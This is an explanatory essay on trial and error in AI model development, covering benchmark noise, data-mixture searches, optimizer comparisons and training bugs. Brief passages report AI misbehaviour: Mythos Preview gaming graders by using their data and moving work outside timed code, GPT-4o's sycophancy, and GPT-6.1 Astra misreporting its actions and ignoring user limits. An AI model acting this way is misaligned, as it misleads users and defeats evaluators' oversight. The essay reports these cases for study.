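All four training methods in the table use reinforcement learning. The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved Qwen2.5-Math by 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but did not improve it on AIME 2025. The team calls this overfitting, meaning that the developers tuned their methods to the older test. The older questions may also have leaked into Qwen's training text, as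 some researchers suspect in the case of the random rewards. AIME 2025 was harder for these models, which could hide some real progress. Both methods did bring clear gains on the larger MATH-500.

The study covers small models from early 2025. Large developers can use many more test questions and repeats, but they are often looking for much smaller gains.

### The luckiest checkpoint and the leaked question

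Noise does more harm when a team chooses a result because it is high. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the team tests each of them once on 30 questions. The best score will be about 90% on average, so the team will believe it has found a checkpoint 10 points better than the rest. With 1,000 questions, the best score will be about 82% on average. The inflation is smaller when the checkpoints come from the same run, because they tend to make similar mistakes. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes the inflation.

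Sometimes a developer reports the best result on purpose. For the chemical and biological risk tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the highest score among several snapshots of the model, to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. That is sensible for a safety test, where overestimating the danger is better than underestimating it. But anyone using the same scores to measure progress between models would need to know how many snapshots of each model Anthropic tested.

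The model Mythos Preview once mistook random variation for an improvement. Asked to speed up a piece of software, it finished the work and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". Anthropic describes that run as about two standard deviations from the norm. By chance, 160 repeats should produce three or four runs at least that fast.

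Leaked questions cause a different error, because repeating the test doesn't remove it. If a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the questions and solves the others with probability *p*, its score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If *p* is 50% and a tenth of the questions leaked, the model scores 55%. A team that had just added the text containing those questions would credit that text with a 5-point gain in mathematical ability. A model can also find the answers during the test. In an exercise on forecasting time series, Mythos Preview found the grader's data and trained its forecasting program on them. In another exercise, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, but caught both and excluded the results.

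### Separately good, together bad

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that changes that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them in one model. The update it discusses included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, which "had looked beneficial individually". One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

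A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while each of two new rewards favours the flattering answer by 1 point. The team gives each new reward a weight of 0.3 and the main one whatever is left:

| Rewards in use | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| Main reward and one new reward | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 |
| Main reward and both new rewards | 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2 |

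If the team adds either new reward alone, training still favours honesty and the team may see improvements elsewhere, but adding both makes training favour flattery. Over many training steps, even a small advantage for flattery can greatly change the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's tests of the combined model did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor check on a reward based on user approval, because flattery can raise both the reward and the trial results.

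A post in OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, given on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later OpenAI described a combination of three changes, but called this an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It had tested the changes separately and released them together, but it published no results for pairs of changes, which could show whether two were enough to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI didn't need this information to solve the immediate problem because it could restore the previous version.

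OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release, and had no earlier version of the model to restore. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model wrote better and completed more demanding tasks alone, but it misreported its own actions more often and did not reliably stay within the limits users set, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. The company was still looking for the cause and hoped to reuse the base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

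### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Sometimes a developer finds the cause, even after several generations of models. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

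The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company broke the count down by user settings. ChatGPT let people choose a personality at the time, and the "Nerdy" option came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

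The instructions alone could have explained this, so OpenAI looked at the training. Among answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, it compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Without comparing answers to the same task, OpenAI could not have ruled out that the reward favoured some subject in which goblins happened to come up.

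Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where this reward had never applied. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from conversations with the instructions to those without them. It also used some of the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could have helped the habit last. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

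The investigation worked because a program can count a word. The team could search millions of answers without asking anyone to judge them, and could break the count down by model, date, personality and reward. An increase in a rare word is also easy to notice. Overfamiliarity, the users' original complaint, has none of these advantages. People disagree about where friendliness becomes excessive, and no search term can find it.

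OpenAI doesn't say why a reward for a nerdy style favoured goblins in particular. Its repair both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and its account doesn't separate the two effects. GPT-5.5 had started training before the repair and used the words more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction against using them to Codex, its programming tool. Still, this case is much better explained than GPT-4o's, because OpenAI could trace the habit from a particular reward to particular examples and on into the next model.

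### The jump to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic instead had to explain why a model was better than expected. Early signs during training suggested that the model, Mythos Preview, would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely. It then gave access only to selected partners because the model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

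To compare this jump with earlier progress, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index gives every model an ability θ and every benchmark a difficulty *b*, and chooses them to match the observed scores as closely as possible. In a common form of the method,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model can get a number even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, many of them private, so its scores don't match the public ones.

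Anthropic fitted one straight line to its leading models up to a chosen point and another to those after it. Depending on the point chosen, progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the later period. The range is wide partly because there are few models. When the break is at the model just before Mythos Preview, the second line is based on little more than those two models. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a simpler measure. The trend through Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress at that rate.

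The figure for Mythos Preview is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. If *a* is 1, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 53% represents a gain of 0.12 in ability, but raising it from 95% to 98% represents a gain of 0.95. A few lucky answers near the top of the scale can therefore move the index eight times as far as they would near 50%. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and that another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

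Anthropic's main concern in explaining the jump was whether earlier AI models had done the research behind it, since its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The company says they had not. It interviewed the people involved and found that "the gains we can identify" came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. It calls this finding its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details are "research-sensitive". Some outside reviewers saw more of those details than the public did.

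Anthropic also argues that any help with building Mythos Preview must have come from older models, so the jump doesn't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research. Staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also depends on compute, and Anthropic calculates that overall progress would be less than twice as fast. The company also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution alone. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and sometimes the credit became unclear once the team reconstructed what had happened.

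This is more candid than most companies have been, but interviews are weak evidence. Researchers may overestimate their own contribution, and Anthropic had a reason to prefer an answer that kept the model below its threshold. Anthropic admits it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model. Even if humans did the research, the public still doesn't know whether the gain came from more compute, better data, a new training method or some combination.

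Comparing Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview gives some evidence about why Mythos Preview is better, but it can't establish the cause, because the two models differ in several undisclosed ways. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and conceded that it was the weaker model. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi takes this as confirmation that Mythos Preview owes its lead to its greater size. Size could explain the lead, but so could a new method that Anthropic had not used in Opus 4.7, or one that works only in very large models. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

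It is also unclear why the model is so good at breaking into software. The blogger uberdavid writes in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that Anthropic did not intend this, but was training the model to program with flawed tasks that rewarded it for finding loopholes, as an attacker does. The tricks Anthropic caught in its own tests show that Mythos Preview could exploit such flaws, but not that it learned to attack software that way. A model that understands code very well might find security holes without practice at cheating. A developer could investigate by repairing the flawed tasks, training a second copy and comparing the two, but that would again mean paying for a large training run.

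### What outsiders can estimate

People outside the companies can't run such experiments, but they can compare many finished models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of the difference in scores on the MMLU-Pro exam came from training compute and how much from other sources. They fitted this equation:

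ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

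They then converted each term into compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left side, so an advantage of *d* on that side is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*d*/0.79). Microsoft's developer term was 1.41, so its advantage over a group of small developers was equivalent to about 61 times as much compute. The gap between large companies is narrower. DeepSeek's factor was 2.3, so Microsoft was about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek by this measure.

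The remainder varied almost as much. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after accounting for the company and release period. A gap of that size separates a score of 30% from one of about 60%. On a mathematics test, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

These factors are uncertain because they depend heavily on the 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the main developers, the figure was 1.10 for models trained with less compute and 0.47 for those trained with more. The same gap in scores would correspond to about 14 times the compute at 1.10 and over 500 times at 0.47. It is safer to conclude that the differences are large than to rely on the exact factor.

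Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explained 14%, while 47% was unexplained. In narrower groups of models from the main developers, the unexplained share fell to between 32% and 39%. Compute mattered more at the frontier, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, used enough compute to explain more than its entire lead over Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first. By the study's equation, GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient for an OpenAI model, which fits its mixed reception. But OpenAI has not disclosed the model's compute, so the study relied on an outside estimate. Leaving out all such estimates did not change the overall pattern.

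The remainder includes the effects of fine-tuning, specialisation and any new method that a company adopted partway through the period, as well as errors in the estimates of compute, so it should not be read as luck. A small model that learned from a larger one's answers will look remarkably efficient, because the equation counts only the small model's training. A company that trained on exam-style questions will also look efficient, for the reasons Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. The study leaves out reasoning models, which have since become the norm at the frontier, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

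### Unknown causes and undisclosed ones

The remainder in this equation includes both unknown causes and causes that someone knows but won't publish. In principle, an outsider could learn the undisclosed causes by reading the company's records, but finding the unknown ones would require new experiments even with full access to those records.

By that standard, the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty was unknown in September 2026, since OpenAI's own staff were still investigating it. The exact mix of changes that spoiled GPT-4o was also unknown, unless OpenAI later tested the missing combinations without saying so. Nobody knows why SwiGLU works, including the companies that use it. The causes of the 40% efficiency gain between two versions of Microsoft's design are probably partly unknown and partly unpublished, since Microsoft may have measured the changes it left unpublished without testing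 how they work together.

Outsiders usually can't apply this test, and they can't learn much from a company's silence. The company may be hiding a valuable method for commercial reasons, or it may have been lucky and have little reason to admit it. Repetition would be better evidence. A company that understands a gain should be able to reproduce it in another model or eliminate it by removing the cause, though it could do both in private.

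There is at least some evidence that Anthropic knows part of what made Mythos Preview better. It showed outside reviewers details that it withheld from the public, and it called those details research-sensitive, which implies that a competitor could use them. But its claim covers only the gains it can identify, and it has not said how much of the total improvement those gains account for.

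## How much of model development is trial and error?

Measured by spending, a large part of model development is trial and error. Estimates for three companies suggest that the training runs behind released models use between a tenth and a quarter of the compute budget for research and development, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Many of these experiments are planned comparisons on small models rather than blind guesses, but developers who rely on them still choose the wrong option often enough to matter.

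### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, or a tenth, went to the final training runs behind its released models, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI based the total on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, after accountants had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion.

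That figure is rough. For GPT-4.5, the estimate assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low values give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. But even if all the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, they would still be only a fifth of the total.

Newer figures come from two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute over a year, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and drops to about 12% without that family of models. OpenAI plans to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026,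 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which still cites the 2024 estimate of how the company divides its research budget.

Besides trial and error, the remaining three-quarters or more of spending covers basic research, the generation of synthetic data, and models that a company trains but never releases. These shares measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or look for the cause of a failed job, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

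### A ladder of eight sizes

Microsoft AI has described testing new ideas on a ladder of models in eight sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active weights. The number of layers determines the rest of each model's design. The width is the number of layers times 256/3, so a model with 12 layers has a width of 1,024 and one with 78 layers has a width of 6,656. Because every model has the same proportions, a new idea is less likely to look good merely because one model had an awkward shape.

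To test a change, the team uses it to train models of several sizes, each with the same number of tokens per active weight, and calculates the efficiency gain at each size (how much more compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss). Gains often shrink as models grow, so the team looks for changes whose gains hold up at larger sizes. Those changes join the baseline that later changes must beat. Testing changes one at a time takes fewer training runs than testing combinations, but it can miss two changes that help only together.

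One such test varied the number of experts, with each token always passing through eight of them. Compared with 256 experts, the efficiency gain was about 1.19 with 512 and 1.35 with 1,024. The team still chose 512, to balance quality against the efficiency of training and running the model.

The team also went against its measurements when choosing a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Versions trained in-house had done somewhat better, but the team took an existing OpenAI tokenizer because Microsoft's tools already worked with it. Since the team knew which option scored higher, this choice was neither a guess nor a result of trial and error.

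Experiments can also mislead for reasons unrelated to size. Many mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens each expert can take and drop the overflow. Microsoft AI found that dropping even a few tokens could change its conclusions about the best way to spread tokens among experts. The team switched to a design that never drops tokens.

### Several thousand small models for one mixture

Choosing the training data is harder, because hundreds of sources can each take any share of the mixture. Even ten categories with five possible shares each would give nearly 10 million combinations.

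In the simplest test, the team raises one source at a time to half of the mixture, trains a model from scratch and measures the loss on held-out text. This shows how much the source helps by itself, but not how much it adds to the others. For example, two collections of physics papers might each help a great deal alone, while the second adds almost nothing to a model already trained on the first.

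The team therefore also tested whole mixtures. It trained several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active weights, varying the proportions around an existing mixture, and looked for relationships between the share of each source and the loss on each kind of text. A formula fitted to these results can predict the loss of untried mixtures, so the team can use earlier trials to choose which mixtures to try next.

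In one part of this work, the team trained 183 models on 61 mixtures at three sizes. Among the best mixtures, any that lowered the loss on code raised it on web text. No experiment can settle which matters more, so the team had to decide based on what it wanted the model to do. It gave code half the weight in its overall measure.

For the released model, the team alternated between two kinds of search. It held the main categories fixed while varying the contents of one, such as the balance between finished code files and records of code changes, and then held the contents fixed while varying the categories. It let no source repeat more than eight times. It then trained a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute and confirmed that the same one was still best. The final training run went through 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics more than five times on average,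 but through the web text only about 0.5 times.

Removing duplicates can also mislead researchers. When the same text appears in two sources, Microsoft AI keeps only the copy in the source it ranks higher, so expanding that source can remove text from the other. A researcher who then tests the lower-ranked source may find it less useful than before, even though nobody changed it directly.

### Two mixtures that changed places

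Searches like this depend on rank invariance, the assumption that the better of two mixtures at a small size will also be better at a large size. Microsoft AI found a case where this was false.

In an earlier generation of models, the team tested how much the pre-training mixture affects later reinforcement learning in coding and in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). It prepared two mixtures. One was about half code, and the other had much more STEM text, to lower the loss on STEM subjects. Small models behaved as predicted, and at 5 billion active weights the STEM-heavy mixture still gave a lower loss on held-out STEM text. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active weights on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the proportions.

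At first the STEM-heavy model had the lower loss on STEM text, as expected. About midway through training the code-heavy model overtook it, and it finished with the lower loss on that text. Even someone watching these full-size runs would have picked the wrong mixture during the first few trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, the two runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly nine-tenths of what the company later used to pre-train its released model.

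A made-up pair of scaling curves shows how such a reversal can arise. Let *x* be compute, with the small experiment at 1:

STEM-heavy loss = 1.00 + 0.20 · *x*^(−0.2)

code-heavy loss = 0.95 + 0.26 · *x*^(−0.2)

| Compute | STEM-heavy | Code-heavy | Lead of the STEM-heavy mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.317 | 1.362 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.210 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.126 | 1.114 | −0.012 |
| 100 | 1.080 | 1.054 | −0.026 |

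A team that tests only at *x* = 1 will choose the STEM-heavy mixture. A team that also tests at 0.1 will see that mixture's lead shrink from 0.045 to 0.010 and should become suspicious. Since the reversal, Microsoft AI has paid close attention to how each mixture's loss changes along the ladder.

The team looked at the loss on individual sources and suspected two of them, both collections of high-quality STEM text that contained more near-duplicates than the other sources and covered less varied material. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one, or about 2.4 trillion tokens against 60 billion over the whole run. The team hypothesizes that such repetitive text was very helpful to a smaller model but less useful to a larger one. After a while, the repetition would only take up space that fresher text could have filled.

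This is plausible, and it would also explain why the curves crossed within a single run. But the two mixtures differed in many other ways, and the extra code may have helped with STEM. A third run, using the STEM-heavy mixture without the two suspected components, would separate these explanations. Microsoft AI doesn't report such a run, which would have taken another 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

### How often small runs pick the right data

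In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how common such reversals are. They assembled 25 training collections, some of them well-known web datasets and others filtered or blended versions of these. They trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with 100 tokens per weight and three random seeds. That made 1,050 models, although most of the repeat runs at the smaller sizes stopped early.

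For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, the winner was the one that gave the 1-billion-weight models the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million weights matched the winner about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Training one of these smaller models takes about 2% of the compute needed for a large one, because it has 15% of the weights and is trained on 15% as many tokens.

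That is good accuracy for a cheap experiment, but it still gets one pair in five wrong. A team that makes ten separate choices at this rate will get eight right on average, and all ten right only about 11% of the time. The errors may do less harm than these figures imply, because they are most likely when two collections perform almost equally well.

Some of the errors come from noise. Scores from repeat runs of a 1-billion-weight model on the same collection could differ by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation) on most tests. Other errors come from true reversals in the collections' ranking, which can't be predicted from results at a single model size. The researchers often saw the trends of different collections cross, but found it difficult to tell real crossings from noise.

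Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to models of several sizes, and for the same compute none led to better choices than ranking models of one size. In principle, using several sizes should help, as in the made-up example. The result also seems to conflict with the lesson Microsoft AI drew from its reversal, possibly because Microsoft AI compares losses, while the *DataDecide* formulas had to predict benchmark scores, which are noisier. Extrapolating a trend magnifies any noise in it. The *DataDecide* formulas were also simple, and the researchers expect better versions to do more.

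The choice of measure had a large effect. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the small models solved too few problems for their scores to be useful in judging the data. The researchers could predict about 80% of the large models' results when they instead used the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer. This did not work for mathematics. BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test, stayed almost unpredictable until the models being compared were nearly the large ones themselves.

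These results are for models of up to 1 billion weights, so the 80% figure may not hold for a frontier run. Outside such a study, developers seldom learn how often they choose the wrong data, because they would also have to train the full-size model on the data they rejected.

### Optimizers that are twice as fast

Comparing optimizers is harder still, because each needs its own settings. AdamW, long the standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight *w*, one of its gradient (*m*) and one of the squared gradient (*v*). At each step,

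new *w* = *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε) − η · λ · *w*

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap don't rescale each weight separately but transform the gradients of a whole layer together, as a matrix. Researchers have claimed that optimizers of this and other new kinds train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

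In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For models up to about half a billion weights, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. They found that many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken its settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. An optimizer that was twice as fast as the poorly tuned AdamW might therefore be no better than a well-tuned one.

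Comparing optimizers with identical settings would be unfair because the best settings differ between them. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with 0.1. After careful tuning, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models. Loss curves could also cross several times while the learning rate fell, so only finished runs gave a reliable ranking.

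Three months later, another careful study reached a different answer. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to each model's size. With these adjustments, Muon, Soap and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong adjustments, their advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings for the larger models explain most of the conflicting results, but they concede that the studies differ too much to reconcile fully.

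An earlier test found a twofold advantage for Muon in models of similar size, so three teams measuring roughly the same thing have found factors of 2, 1.4 and 1.1. Results can easily vary this much because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Equipment also affects the results. A separate benchmark found that two modified forms of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the benchmark's small batches, which suited the few chips it seems to have used.

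Developers have had to choose an optimizer without agreement on which is best. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and Microsoft AI used AdamW for its 2026 model.

### Repairs in the middle of a run

OpenAI's staff expect bugs in their training runs, even though planned experiments depend on software working as its programmers intended. "It is very unlikely that we launch a run and it doesn't have bugs," one of them said in the video conversation about GPT-4.5, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes.

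One bug in that run caused crashes so rarely, once every hundred or thousand steps, that the team could easily have ignored it. The run also had several other symptoms that seemed unrelated to each other. Staff voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in a simple function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library, although the team had first suspected its own, more complicated code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum. According to TIMEWELL, it accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory, but only for certain data and along a path through the code that few programs use.

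An engineer found the faulty line by reading through the code, and correcting it made all the symptoms go away. This is about as complete as an explanation of a repair during training can be, since the team knew what was wrong, when it happened and why. But the team had judged poorly where to look for the fault.

Hugging Face had a more expensive surprise with SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. After a trillion tokens of training, the model was doing worse than it should, although nothing had crashed and it was still learning. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) promises details that technical reports leave out, since "those reports only show what worked". *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, says the team noticed the problem only because it was rigorously comparing the run's progress.

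*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes an error in a model's starting weights that forced the team to restart the training run. The software split each layer across several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism, and every chip used the same seed to generate its starting weights. The team fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed.

This could harm a model. Suppose two chips each hold half of a feed-forward layer and start with identical weights. Both halves receive the same input, compute the same output and get the same gradient, so they stay identical after every update. The layer then has only half as many distinct units as its designers intended. Rounding differences might eventually make the halves differ, but much of the layer's capacity would be wasted until then.

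The same run had also kept slowing down. The program that feeds text to the chips was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and replacing the program fixed the slowdown. In both cases the team could explain why its fix worked.

Instability is harder to explain than bugs. Problems like the unstable loss in Marin's 32-billion-weight run may not come from a faulty line of code, and Microsoft AI's loss spikes went away without intervention. When a team goes back to an earlier checkpoint and the second attempt succeeds, it may have avoided an unlucky sequence of data or just drawn a luckier one, and it doesn't need to find out which. OpenAI's staff told an interviewer that judging whether a run is healthy sometimes feels like "reading tea leaves".

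### Choosing what to try, and when to gamble

No team can test every idea, so researchers have to guess which ones are worth testing. Interconnects describes this process for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's project to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 models. From mid-July to late November 2024, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, including some from competitors. At least 80% of the experiments used the model with 8 billion weights and took less than a day. About 19% used the 70-billion-weight model and took two or three days, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion.

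Results from the small model carried over very well to the larger ones, and changing the base model caused more trouble than changing the model size. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and many new models appeared in the last few weeks. Routine work on the data was the most reliable source of progress.

OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5 similarly but on a much larger scale. The team began about a year before the run, introduced new features in a careful order and checked in large trial runs that their benefits lasted. Even so, according to Deciphr AI, one of the team's bigger surprises was how different parts of the design scaled, and some changes it made during the run helped more than expected.

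A team may stop testing and take a chance, which researchers call a "yolo run", from "you only live once". Interconnects says that managing these runs well is a sought-after skill, and warns against leaders who impose technical decisions that experiments don't support. It adds that so many techniques work that even such decisions don't always fail. A run's success is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

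Trying many changes at once can be rational. Suppose a team has ten changes, each with a 5% chance of ruining a run. If it tries all ten together, the run will succeed 60% of the time, and the team will need no more runs. If the run fails, usually only one change caused the failure, and the team can find it in three or four more runs by halving the list each time. Testing the changes separately would always take ten runs.

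The calculation works for changes that might do obvious damage, but not for a change that adds half a point, because a gain that small is too hard to detect in a combined run.

No one knows how many decisions fall into each category. Microsoft AI doesn't count its decisions by kind, and the number can't be worked out from the spending figures, because one setting may take thousands of runs and another none. Its technical report does have examples from across the whole range. The team chose the data mixture through an extensive search, tested high dropout on the ladder, and rounded the number of attention heads to suit the hardware. For other settings, such as a weight decay of 0.1 for most of the model, the report gives a value without a reason. These values may come from tests that the company didn't report or from habits that nobody has questioned, and an outsider can't tell which.

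### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments of this kind, which removes one limit on trial and error, the time of the people who write the code and watch the runs. More attempts will turn up more improvements, but also more false ones, like the lucky measurement that Claude Mythos Preview recorded as a new best. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 really help. Its test detects 80% of the good ideas and wrongly approves 5% of the useless ones:

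| | Ideas | Approved once | Approved twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really help | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Useless | 950 | about 48 | about 2 |

After one round of testing, more than half of the approved changes do nothing. Repeating the test on new seeds removes nearly all of these ineffective changes but also rejects eight more good ideas. An agent therefore needs to know when to repeat a test as well as how to run one.

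Even when an improvement is real, the agent may have only carried out a person's idea, as Mythos Preview did in some of the cases Anthropic investigated. That kind of help speeds up the search for better recipes but doesn't necessarily explain why they work.

An agent could look for explanations, but it would have to choose experiments that distinguish between two possible causes, even when those experiments are unlikely to improve the score. For Microsoft AI's two mixtures, an agent could easily propose the missing run without the repetitive sources, and could test the idea on small models in the meantime. But the reversal appeared only in large models, so someone would still have to pay for a full-size run mainly to explain the result.

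## Could theory replace trial and error?

A theory that could predict how two data mixtures will compare at full size would remove the need for a full-size training run to test them. Nobody has one, but theorists can already calculate a few training settings that developers used to find by searching. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a science is emerging from results like these. They admit that the field found its training methods "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They also write that work with large models "remains more alchemy than science", repeating the word "alchemy" from the 2017 dispute.

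### Learning mechanics

The paper's 14 authors propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory of how training moves a model's weights. As in the physics of gases, the theory would describe averages over many parts, such as the loss, and leave out the path of each weight. It would also have to make numerical predictions that experiments could prove wrong. Researchers can record every weight and gradient in a training run, so in the authors' view the obstacle is complexity, not secrecy. They cite five bodies of work, each of which still has large gaps:

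| Body of work | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks with exact solutions | Linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first | No general solution for realistic, non-linear networks |
| Infinitely large networks | Very wide networks may or may not learn new internal features, depending on the scale of their starting weights | Researchers don't know which version of infinite depth matters |
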